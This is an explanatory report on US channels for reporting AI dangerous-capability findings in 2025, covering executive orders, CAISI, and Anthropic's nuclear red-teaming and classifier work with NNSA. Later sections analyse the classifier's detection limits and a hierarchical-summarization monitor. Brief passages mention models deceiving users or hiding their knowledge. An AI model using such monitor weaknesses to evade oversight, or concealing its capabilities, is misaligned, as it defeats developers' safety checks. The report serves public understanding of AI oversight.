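# National-security partnerships as the US channel for AI developers' dangerous-capability findings in 2025

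## What ways did US developers have to report dangerous capabilities in 2025?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, test those models before release to learn, among other things, whether they could help someone build a weapon, break into a power company's network or cause harm on a comparable scale. Evidence that a model could do so is a dangerous-capability finding. In 2025, US developers had no federal duty to report such findings. They had voluntary arrangements with federal agencies, mainly the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (the Center) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains US nuclear weapons and works against their spread. Those arrangements took shape under President Biden and outlasted the reporting duty he had tried to create alongside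 them.

In an invented example of a finding, a company pays chemists to pose as an untrained person who wants to make a nerve agent, a few weeks before it releases a chatbot. This is red-teaming, which means testing a model by deliberately trying to draw harmful behaviour from it. In most conversations the model refuses or gives only information they could find in a library. In a few, it identifies the mistake that would have stopped an amateur and explains how to fix it. The company repeats the test on a version of the model that does not refuse, to measure the capability that refusals hide, and gets the same help more often. It now has evidence that the model could help a novice past a step where novices usually fail.

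Companies also get findings in more routine ways, by scoring models on sets of expert questions, running trials that compare novices who have the model with novices who have only the internet, and monitoring conversations after release. Some findings concern misalignment, meaning evidence that a model itself acts against its developer's or user's intentions, for example by deceiving them. Federal policy in 2023 treated deception by a model as a danger comparable to weapons, but by the middle of 2025 deception had largely dropped out of the federal testing brief for American models.

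### The reporting duty of order 14110

The United States came closest to a reporting duty with Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", defined as broadly applicable models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health (Federal Register, 2023). Examples included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse, so a company could not have avoided it by pointing out that its released chatbot usually refuses dangerous requests.

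Biden gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing such models or had shown an intent to. The companies would have to keep the government informed about their training plans and security, who held the model weights (the numerical parameters that determine a model's outputs), how the model had performed in red-teaming, and what they had done in response. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, was to write the guidance for that red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any testing they had done on four subjects: biological weapons in the hands of non-state actors, the discovery and exploitation of software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

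The interim list omitted nuclear and chemical weapons, although the definition included both. Biden dealt with them partly by telling the Energy Department to build its own tools for testing models on nuclear, biological and chemical threats. The list also covered only testing "that the company has conducted", so a developer that had not tested for a danger had nothing to report about it.

Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 10^23 if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequence data. Owners also had to report computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach 10^26 operations in about 11.6 days.

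Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, describes as a Cold War-era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. This was a weaker legal basis than a statute about AI would have been. Biden instructed the Commerce Secretary to impose the reporting duty on companies, and any later president could withdraw that instruction. President Trump did so on his first day back in office, 20 January 2025, through Executive Order 14148. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service explainer on a 2026 order that takes up some of the same tasks, confirms the date and order number. The Service reads the 2026 order as widening voluntary oversight without introducing licensing.

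### Voluntary testing, August to October 2024

In August 2024, while order 14110's reporting duty was still in force, the US AI Safety Institute, a body inside NIST and the Center's predecessor, signed voluntary memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after public release, though no law required them to. Order 14110 had companies test their models and report to the government, whereas under the agreements the government runs its own tests and may well be the one that discovers a problem and has to tell the company.

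Biden made this approach national policy on 24 October 2024 through the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which repeatedly describes testing as voluntary. The memorandum made the AI Safety Institute the government's primary point of contact with private AI developers and assigned it to lead unclassified evaluations of models before their public release. These evaluations were to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and "system autonomy", plus other risks as appropriate, including those to privacy, freedom from discrimination and freedom of expression. The memorandum expressly excluded nuclear risk from the Institute's role and assigned it to the Energy Department.

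The memorandum assigned classified testing to other agencies. The National Security Agency, through its AI Security Center, had 120 days to develop the ability to run rapid classified tests of whether a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department, acting mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), had the same 120 days to start building a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks, with infrastructure for both classified and unclassified tests. The day after the memorandum, the department announced in *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* (2024) that it and NNSA were leading work to understand and reduce the risks. The department then had to complete a first nuclear evaluation of a frontier model within 30 days of receiving it, testing the model as it stood and, where appropriate, after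 fine-tuning (further training on selected material) that might bring out more ability.

The memorandum split responsibility for biological and chemical risks among three agencies, although Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, summarised it as making the Department of Homeland Security responsible for them. The Institute kept the unclassified tests. For the classified ones, the Department of Energy, Homeland Security and the Institute had 210 days to draw up a roadmap together. Homeland Security was to supply expertise and threat information, and Energy was to set up a pilot project with suitable facilities. So in October 2024, no agency yet had a working classified test for the danger in the chemists' example.

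The White House also specified what should happen to test results. Every agency that tested AI systems was to share its results with the Institute within 30 days, subject to the protections for classified information. If the Institute or another agency concluded that a model's capabilities could be used to significantly harm public safety, the Institute would be the main channel for telling the developer and recommending remedies. At least once a year, the Institute was to send the president a summary of the findings from assessments "conducted by or shared with" it, with a judgment on whether each problem had needed fixing and whether the fix had worked. The phrase "shared with" could cover a company's own findings, but the memorandum did not require companies to share any. The Department of Energy was to send the president a similar yearly report on nuclear risk.

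The earliest deadline in the testing provisions, 120 days after the memorandum was issued, fell on 21 February 2025, a month after Trump took office. The Institute's first tests of at least two frontier models were due by 22 April, and the first reports to the president by 21 July. Biden had issued the memorandum to fulfil an instruction in order 14110. Trump revoked that order, but this did not necessarily revoke the memorandum.

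The Institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), in which experts from Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health test models for national-security risks. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the taskforce kept growing after the Institute became the Center, and by May 2026 it had members from more than ten agencies.

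### The reset of 2025

Trump's replacement policy began with Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence", which he signed on 23 January 2025 and which called for an action plan within 180 days (AI Law Wiki, *America's AI Action Plan*). The Institute's future remained unclear for some months, and it was absent from the Paris AI summit that winter. At the end of May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration had settled on a new name that kept the word "Safety". One of them had seen a draft press release that left the body with largely the same responsibilities.

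On 3 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced plans to turn the Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The tasks he listed for the Center are much closer to the October 2024 memorandum than that language suggests. The Center stays inside NIST and remains industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing, which is nearly the same wording as the memorandum.

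The second of the six tasks Lutnick gave the Center is the most relevant to developers with something to report. The Center is to establish voluntary agreements "with private sector AI developers and evaluators", lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may pose risks to national security, and "focus on demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Lutnick added evaluators, the outside organisations that test models, to the memorandum's wording. Because the evaluations are unclassified, the Center's testers can establish that a model explains a dangerous procedure, but another agency has to make any comparison with secret weapons data or current intelligence.

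Lutnick did not define "demonstrable". A demonstrable risk is most naturally one that a tester can show in a current model, rather than one that researchers predict for later models. The list is introduced by "such as", so it does not bar the Center from testing for other risks. But it keeps three of the four subjects named in the memorandum and drops the fourth, system autonomy, along with privacy and discrimination. These omissions were probably deliberate, since the list otherwise follows the old one closely.

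The remaining tasks point partly in other directions. The Center is to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the state of international competition;
- look for security vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior";
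- coordinate with Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, the White House science office and the intelligence agencies on methods and tests;
- represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

Lutnick mentioned covert behaviour only as something to look for in an adversary's product. His statement included no equivalent of the October 2024 deadlines, the 30-day rule for sharing results or the yearly report to the president. He also did not explain how a company should hand over a finding it had made itself. He could not have bound companies with a press statement, but he could have told them where to send findings and what would happen next.

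The Action Plan followed on 23 July and is archived in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). In a section on evaluating frontier models for national-security risks, the White House warned that the most powerful systems might soon pose novel risks in cyberattacks and in the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It argued for testing American models in particular because the United States leads in AI, so the dangers in its models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will soon have. The Center was to lead the evaluations "in partnership with frontier AI developers" and with agencies expert in each kind of weapon. Its role included nuclear risks, which the memorandum had excluded from the Institute's remit.

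The White House also asked the Center to convene federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year to compare methods, and suggested that regulators might "over time" explore using evaluations when applying existing law. It conceded that the inner workings of frontier systems are poorly understood, and proposed a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output) and on controlling AI systems. The plan's introduction, which the Washington think tank CNAS reprints with staff comments in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), includes a promise to monitor for "emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". That is broader than Lutnick's "demonstrable risks" of seven weeks earlier. But the White House assigned no testing to go with this promise, and the control work was research into how models function, with no provision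 for companies to report what they had seen their own models do.

These were all recommended actions for federal agencies. On duties, the plan praised Trump for rescinding Order 14110, which it said had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime". "Foreshadowed" is fair, because the order had not yet established such a regime.

The Center changed its name again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. On 29 September, Trump signed an order directing agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI", as Compton (2026) reported for Fox Business in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats Lutnick's June 2025 task list almost word for word, including "demonstrable risks", with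 the new abbreviation.

### Which agency took which finding

For a developer in the second half of 2025, the documents add up to roughly this:

| What the finding concerns | Unclassified testing | Classified testing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The Center | National Security Agency |
| Biological and chemical weapons | The Center | Energy and Homeland Security, at the planning stage in October 2024 |
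| Nuclear and radiological weapons | NNSA | NNSA |
| A model acting on its own or deceiving people | The Institute, under "system autonomy", until the reset; afterwards no agency by name | No agency by name |

The right-hand column is less certain than the middle one. It is based on the division of classified work in the October 2024 memorandum, which the officials who reset the policy in 2025 did not restate or openly replace. Lutnick told the Center only to coordinate with the departments concerned. The middle column is based on the June statement, except for the nuclear row, which also comes from the memorandum.

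The company with the nerve-agent result would have reported it to the Center if it had an agreement and chose to do so. If its chemists had instead noticed that the model was hiding how much it knew, the company could still have told the Center's staff, but Lutnick had not assigned them to ask about that.

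## Why does testing for nuclear risk need the Energy Department?

The October 2024 memorandum assigned nuclear risk to the Energy Department instead of the AI Safety Institute. The department has the experts, and although a company could hire nuclear engineers too, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 is a harder problem. Under the Act, much of what a tester would need to know is secret, even if the tester works it out without the government's help.

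### Restricted Data

Under the Act, this information is Restricted Data. The definition, which *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) reproduces, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (essentially plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes anything the government has declassified or removed from the category under section 142 of the Act, which is why universities can teach reactor physics.

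Most government secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but information is Restricted Data as soon as it fits the definition, even if it did not come from the government or government research. A physicist at a private company could in principle produce some while working at a desk.

Suppose a company hires nuclear engineers to test a chatbot. They ask about the design of a weapon, and the model gives a detailed answer with figures. The engineers may not be able to check those figures against the open literature, because the government has kept the relevant ones out of it. If they calculate the figures themselves, their notes arguably become Restricted Data, and a correct answer from the model may also fall under the definition. The better the company gets at checking its model's answers, the more likely it is to hold material that the law keeps secret.

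A company testing its own model for nuclear risk lacks correct answers to check the model's against. The government will not give it the correct figures to keep, and the company cannot easily produce its own. The Energy Department's running list of what it has declassified helps with the easy cases, but when an answer goes beyond that list, only someone who knows the secret material can tell whether the model has reached it or has made a plausible mistake. Prosecution is probably not the main worry, because the offence that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* describes is communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation, and a company testing its own product for safety intends neither.

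Companies can test for biological risk using detailed grading rubrics, but an equally detailed rubric for a nuclear weapon would almost certainly be Restricted Data. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* (February 2025) describes a trial in which volunteers had 12 hours over two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Some had the model with its safeguards removed, and others had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte graded their plans against a detailed rubric.

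### Anthropic's partnership with NNSA

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, left nuclear testing to the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). It published reports on new models, often called system cards, in February, May, September and November 2025, and stated in each that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own.

In the same four model reports, Anthropic dates its "formal partnership" with NNSA to February 2024. But in a post about a laboratory event in February 2025, Anthropic wrote that in April 2024 it had become the first frontier lab to work with NNSA and the Energy Department's national laboratories on evaluation, and an August 2025 post also gives April as the month when the two "partnered". Both dates could be right if the partnership became formal in February and NNSA began testing in April. The model reports are the better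 authority for the formal start because all four give the February date. The September and November reports also link to the August post, so Anthropic either sees no conflict between the dates or didn't notice one.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (November 2024) supports the April date for the testing, reporting that NNSA had been red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet since then. The pilot was to run through February 2025 so that the agency could also red-team Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon Web Services to prepare the model for government use. It told Axios that, as far as it knew, this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said the agency's expertise left it "uniquely situated to support this type of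 evaluation".

Restricted Data has its own handling rules, so a top secret system is not necessarily one on which people may handle it. NNSA did not announce its first cloud environment with enterprise-wide authorisation for secret and Restricted Data, again with Amazon, until 2026, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. NNSA's testers in 2024 may therefore have had to compare Claude's answers with the secret data outside the system that ran Claude. Anthropic refers only to a "secure environment" in its 2025 accounts.

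Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and NNSA was still testing it in the pilot months later. A bad result could have led Anthropic to add safeguards or change its next model, but it would have come too late to affect the decision to release this one.

Axios doubted at the time that partnerships of this kind would survive the change of president. This one did, and after a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and NNSA began to build safeguards together. It is much less clear which later models NNSA tested. The paragraph on nuclear risk is almost identical in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its May 2025 report on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, its *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (September 2025), and its November report on Claude Opus 4.5. The paragraph refers to testing "our AI models" in general, without specifying whether NNSA had tested the model in question or had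 done so before release.

The doubt is greater for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic left external red-teaming by experts out of its weapons testing for that model, though it may have meant only the biology experts. It relied instead on comparisons with Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which already had its stricter safeguards. It also left the nuclear paragraph unchanged, so outsiders could not tell from it whether NNSA had looked at Claude Sonnet 4.5 at all. Anthropic could be specific about government testing, as in November, when it named the Center and Britain's AI Security Institute as having tested Claude Opus 4.5 before deployment.

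Anthropic had changed its presentation by June 2026. The contents list of its report on Claude Sonnet 5 divides the summary of findings into autonomy and "chemical and biological risks", and neither heading includes nuclear risk. The change may only be a new layout. It came in the year the Energy Department reviewed its contracts with Anthropic, but the headings alone are not evidence that testing for nuclear risk had stopped.

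### What the company and the agency exchange

Put together, Anthropic's accounts from 2025 describe roughly this sequence:

1. Anthropic makes a Claude model available in the secure environment.
2. NNSA staff try to draw dangerous nuclear information out of the model and assess what it gives them.
3. NNSA sends back what Anthropic calls "only high-level metrics and guidance", in order to protect sensitive nuclear information.
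4. After the first year of testing, NNSA also gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may concern weapons development rather than energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it, and it supplied some example prompts.
5. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier for spotting such conversations, wrote artificial test prompts, and sent NNSA the classifier's verdicts on them.
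6. NNSA checked the verdicts, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the cycle.

NNSA keeps its classified information throughout, and Anthropic does not pass on its users' conversations. An Anthropic spokesperson said privacy was the reason for writing more than 300 artificial prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* (2025).

The exchange of information favours the government. Anthropic leaves some of its thresholds and results for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks out of its public reports because it considers them sensitive, but it shares the complete assessment with its external red-teaming and pre-deployment evaluation partners. If those partners include the National Nuclear Security Administration, as the wording suggests, the agency sees nearly everything the company knows about how useful its model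 would be to a weapon-maker, while the company sees only a summary of what the agency knows.

As under the AI Safety Institute's agreements, the government makes the finding, but in nuclear testing it also withholds most of the detail from the developer. A summary might be enough to decide whether to release a model, but it is much less useful to an engineer who wants to remove a dangerous ability and needs to know which answers alarmed the testers. The indicator list partly solves this problem by letting Anthropic look for the conversations that worry NNSA without learning what a correct answer would contain.

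The public learns less about the results than Anthropic does. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. In the 2025 reports, it writes that it does not publish the results, and that they "inform the co-development of targeted safety measures". The public therefore does not know whether NNSA ever concluded that a Claude model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. The agency's work on a classifier after a year of red-teaming is weak evidence that it saw something worth guarding against, though it might have wanted a classifier as a precaution anyway.

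The secrecy also limits how far outsiders can check Anthropic's decisions. The company's safety policy sets a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain such a weapon and use it. In May 2025 Anthropic concluded that it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it released the model with stricter safeguards. The evidence it published for that decision was about biology, and outsiders cannot tell whether NNSA had a view of the model or how much that view affected the decision.

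### Nuclear testing by other developers

In their 2025 model reports, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all described some testing for nuclear risk. None of those tests involved NNSA, and as far as the companies disclosed, none involved Restricted Data.

OpenAI was the most direct about the information its nuclear testing lacked. In its *Deep research System Card*, published on 25 February 2025 for a tool that searches the web and writes reports, OpenAI said it had not used classified information or Restricted Data, which limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. A comprehensive evaluation, it wrote, "will require collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy". Based on the unclassified information it had, OpenAI believed that the tool could not meaningfully help anyone develop a radiological or nuclear weapon. Two days later, it made the same judgment about another model,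 with the same caveat, in its *GPT-4.5 System Card*.

Both judgments relied on two sets of multiple-choice questions written by Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT. The first has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, including enrichment and weapons physics. The second has 87 questions that require expert or tacit knowledge, on subjects such as evading radiation detectors, stealing medical isotopes and improvising a nuclear device. Deep research scored highest on both, with 77% and 74%. These scores are hard to interpret as measures of danger because an author without secret data can ask only questions with public answers. A high score therefore shows that a model has mastered public knowledge, but not how far beyond it the model could go.

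OpenAI gave another reason for calm: fissile material and the plant to enrich it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to hide. If material is the bottleneck, a model that knew secret design details would add little for most groups, and testing without the Energy Department misses less than it seems to. This argument is reasonable for nuclear explosives but weaker for radiological devices, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion and need no enrichment. OpenAI's own questions cover the theft of medical and industrial radioactive sources. The argument also does not apply to a group or state that already has fissile material.

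Early in 2025, OpenAI agreed that researchers at the Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories would use its models, partly for a programme on reducing the risk of nuclear war, according to Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety*. Under that deal the laboratories were customers for the models. A few weeks later, OpenAI still described a full nuclear evaluation with the Energy Department as something to come.

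Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that an external group, unnamed in that passage, tested the model for radiological and nuclear risk. The group first asked single questions about every step towards an attack, then held longer conversations on the most dangerous topics. It rated the answers for accuracy, for whether someone could act on them, and for whether they had both peaceful and harmful uses. It found them accurate but without enough technical detail to act on. It did not measure uplift, meaning how much better people do with the model than without it.

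Amazon hired a private firm, Nemesys Insights. According to *The Amazon Nova Family of Models* (2025), the testers began with red-teaming about non-state groups acquiring or using illicit radiological and nuclear material, then moved on to scripted prompts and uplift studies. Private testers may be able to contribute most on illicit material. How a criminal group might get a radioactive source is a question about theft, smuggling and lax security, and an expert can judge much of a model's answer without Restricted Data. On weapon design, though, neither Google's testers nor Amazon's had any evident way around the limit that OpenAI described.

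### The Frontier Model Forum

The large developers could share what they learn through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Major labs already use it to share a virology test, according to Anthropic. The test, made by the biosecurity group SecureBio, uses images and multiple-choice questions. SecureBio published the average score of human experts, 22.1%, so every company can compare its models with the same figure.

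The Frontier Model Forum also has a nuclear programme. According to its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, the programme aims to develop a shared understanding of threats, evaluations and safeguards, and to identify priorities for further research. It draws on member companies and outside specialists in nuclear security, non-proliferation and disarmament. The page includes no results or common test. The Forum warns that publishing on the subject could itself spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and will release material only after experts have reviewed it.

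In August 2025 Anthropic promised to share its approach to the classifier with the Forum, as a blueprint that other developers could follow "in partnership with NNSA". A company spokesperson told FedScoop that others could easily adopt the tool. That may be true, since the classifier is meant to recognise worrying conversations with any company's model. But it would not measure how much knowledge of weapon design another developer's model contains. To find that out, the developer would still have to give NNSA access to the model and, if Anthropic's experience is a guide, accept a summary in return.

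## How does the nuclear-risk classifier work, and how good is it?

Anthropic announced its nuclear classifier on 21 August 2025 and reported 96% accuracy. The classifier is an AI system that labels conversations with Claude as concerning or benign, and Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter. It monitors how people use Claude, whereas NNSA's red-teaming was meant to measure how much Claude knows about weapons. A high accuracy score is therefore no evidence that a model was safe to release.

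### How Anthropic and NNSA built it

Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators, which neither organization has published. As a hypothetical example, the list might help distinguish a student asking why power reactors run on low-enriched uranium from someone asking how to hide an enrichment plant from inspectors.

Such a list can be much less secret than the knowledge behind it, because a classifier has to recognise a worrying question but need not contain the answer. For example, it can flag a request for the dimensions of a weapon part without holding the dimensions. This probably made the project possible, since Anthropic could build a working filter without handling Restricted Data. But if Claude answered a harmless-looking physics question with something close to a secret figure, the classifier would presumably miss it, because only a person or system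 with access to the figure could recognise the match.

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier, but the company did not explain how. Developers can train a small model on many examples labelled using such a list, or they can put the list in a general model's instructions and ask it to classify conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic used NNSA's material to "train and test" the tool, which suggests the first method. The classifier produces scores, so it also needed a cut-off above which a conversation counts as concerning. A lower cut-off catches more dangerous conversations but wrongly flags more innocent ones. Anthropic published results for only one cut-off.

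Anthropic ran the classifier on concerning and benign test prompts, and NNSA confirmed that the scores matched the intended labels. NNSA could vouch for those labels with more authority than anyone at Anthropic. But the test was weaker than an independent one, because Anthropic built the classifier from NNSA's indicators and wrote the test prompts from NNSA's examples. A high score therefore mainly shows that the classifier learned NNSA's criteria. The test relied on NNSA's judgment that those criteria cover the questions a real weapon-builder would ask. Repeated rounds of checking and adjustment may also have inflated the score, if Anthropic measured the final version on prompts that had already guided its adjustments. The company did not report whether it used those prompts or fresh ones.

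### Why the test prompts were synthetic

The test prompts were synthetic, generated by Anthropic instead of taken from users. Anthropic told FedScoop that the reason was privacy, but government secrecy mattered just as much. Testing a classifier on real conversations requires someone to read each one and judge whether it is dangerous. Anthropic had promised to protect its users' data, and NNSA could not share the knowledge needed to judge the conversations. Synthetic prompts let the agency judge text that no user had written, using examples it had already agreed to share. Anthropic wrote that this gap between a security agency and a private company was the hardest part of the project, harder than any technical problem.

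Real conversations would have had another drawback, which Anthropic did not mention, because attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon must be extremely rare. If ten in every million conversations were of that kind, the company would have had to search 23 million to find 230, and someone would have had to recognise each one.

Anthropic acknowledged that its synthetic test data "provided clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges", while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Someone who wants help with a weapon has good reason to disguise the request. They might pose as a novelist or a museum curator, split a question into innocent parts, or use the vocabulary of reactor engineering. Anthropic did not say whether any of the test prompts were disguised, and its description suggests that few were.

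### What 96% accuracy means

Anthropic published three figures from the test:

- The classifier flagged 94.8% of the concerning prompts. This is its detection rate.
- It flagged none of the benign prompts, so its false-positive rate in the test was zero.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. This is its accuracy, which the headline rounded to 96%.

The remaining 5.2% were harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Axios first described them as benign conversations mislabelled as harmful, and later corrected its story.

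The accuracy figure depends on the share of test prompts that were concerning, which can be calculated from the published figures. Since all the errors were misses, the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by that share. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 gives about 73%, or between roughly 71% and 75% after allowing for rounding. This is far higher than the share of concerning prompts in the traffic Claude receives. With an even split of prompts, the same classifier's accuracy would have been 97.4%.

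The smallest test of more than 300 prompts that fits the published percentages would have about 230 concerning prompts, of which the classifier missed 12, and between 79 and 90 benign ones. This assumes that the figures come from one test on the 300-odd prompts FedScoop reported, not from a later or smaller round. These counts are consistent with the caption of Anthropic's published chart, in which the classifier gets every benign exchange right and almost 95% of the harmful ones.

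Eighty benign prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of benign conversations would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 80 of them without a mistake (0.963^80). A tester who saw no false alarms could say, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate was below about 3.7%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 benign prompts without an error. The detection rate is more reliable because the test included 230 concerning prompts, but 12 misses among them are still compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 91% to 97%.

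These limits also assume that the benign prompts were a fair sample of what innocent people ask about nuclear matters. Anthropic concluded from the absence of false positives that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". About 80 invented prompts could not support that conclusion. The same announcement described real conversations that the classifier had flagged by mistake, although those were about current events, not education, medicine or research.

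### Rare dangers in heavy traffic

The false-positive rate matters so much because dangerous conversations are rare. Apart from the detection rate, the numbers in this example are invented, since Anthropic has not published the real ones. If ten in a million conversations were genuine attempts to get help with a nuclear weapon, the classifier would catch about nine of them at the published detection rate. If it also wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, that would add about 1,000 innocent conversations. Slightly under 1% of the flagged conversations would then be real attempts.

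In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *b* the share of all conversations that are concerning, then:

share of flags that are genuine = *d* × *b* / (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

When *b* is tiny, the result depends almost entirely on how *f* compares with *b*. Keeping ten attempts per million and 94.8% detection, the outcome for different false-positive rates is:

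| False-positive rate | False flags per million conversations | Flags that are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 1 in 3,900 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.001% | about 10 | about half |

Anthropic's test results are consistent with all of these rows, though only barely with the first. Accuracy is useless for choosing between them, because a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.999% accurate on the same million conversations.

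The first row is too pessimistic, however, because most of a million conversations are about recipes, homework and code, which a nuclear classifier should hardly ever flag. The benign prompts in the test were presumably harder cases about energy, medicine or policy, so the 3.7% limit should apply only to innocent conversations on nuclear subjects. If there were 1,000 of those per million and the classifier never erred on anything else, a 3.7% rate would produce 37 false flags beside nine or ten true ones, which reviewers could manage. But if the classifier also wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the other conversations, that would add about 100 more false flags.

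The illustration also helps to explain why the classifier, once in use, flagged conversations that were only about the news during what Anthropic called "recent events in the Middle East", presumably the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites that June. During a war over a nuclear programme, many more people ask about enrichment and warheads, while the number trying to build a bomb probably stays the same. If innocent nuclear conversations rose from 1,000 to 10,000 per million, false flags would rise from 37 to 370 without any change in the classifier. The error rate probably rose too, since a question about how close a country is to a weapon resembles the questions that NNSA wanted flagged more than a question about medical isotopes does.

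### The second stage

Anthropic handled the false flags by using another system, hierarchical summarization, which reviewed several flagged conversations together and correctly identified them as discussions of current events. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had described the method six months earlier in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*. They developed it for a version of Claude that can operate a computer, where one click isn't enough to tell software testing from a scheme to defraud advertisers.

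A language model first summarizes each exchange, which may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or word fragments) long, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and whether anything happened in the real world as a result. The model then reads many of these summaries at once, typically all from one user, and writes a report that describes the overall pattern, assesses possible harm, and cites particular exchanges. A person can read those exchanges to check the report.

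Context helps in judging the news conversations. A single question about how quickly a country could enrich uranium to weapons grade is ambiguous, but much less so when the same person also asks about a ceasefire and the price of oil. A classifier that scores each exchange separately cannot use those other questions.

If the second stage cleared 99% of the 1,000 false flags in the illustration and kept 95% of the true ones, reviewers would be left with about ten false flags and nine true ones. Those percentages are also invented, and Anthropic has published no error rates for the second stage on nuclear conversations. The nearest evidence is about computer use, where staff compared summaries with the original exchanges and judged 96% accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred and 98% complete enough. Sumers and colleagues found the reports on overall patterns harder to evaluate because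 these contain more inference, and they called the work early research with room to improve. They also kept the summariser's instructions secret to make it harder for users to write text that misleads it.

Reviewing flagged conversations cannot catch the 5.2% of harmful ones that the classifier misses. One remedy is to lower the first classifier's threshold so that it flags more. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which deals with attempts to talk models out of their safeguards, describes a design in which a lightweight classifier screens every exchange and a slower, more accurate one examines only what the first flags. The first classifier can flag more because a flag leads to closer examination, not a refusal. By that logic, Anthropic's published setting, with no false alarms and one miss in twenty, is a strange choice for a first stage, though it would suit a tool that acted on its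 own. The company may have used a different setting on real traffic, but it has not said so.

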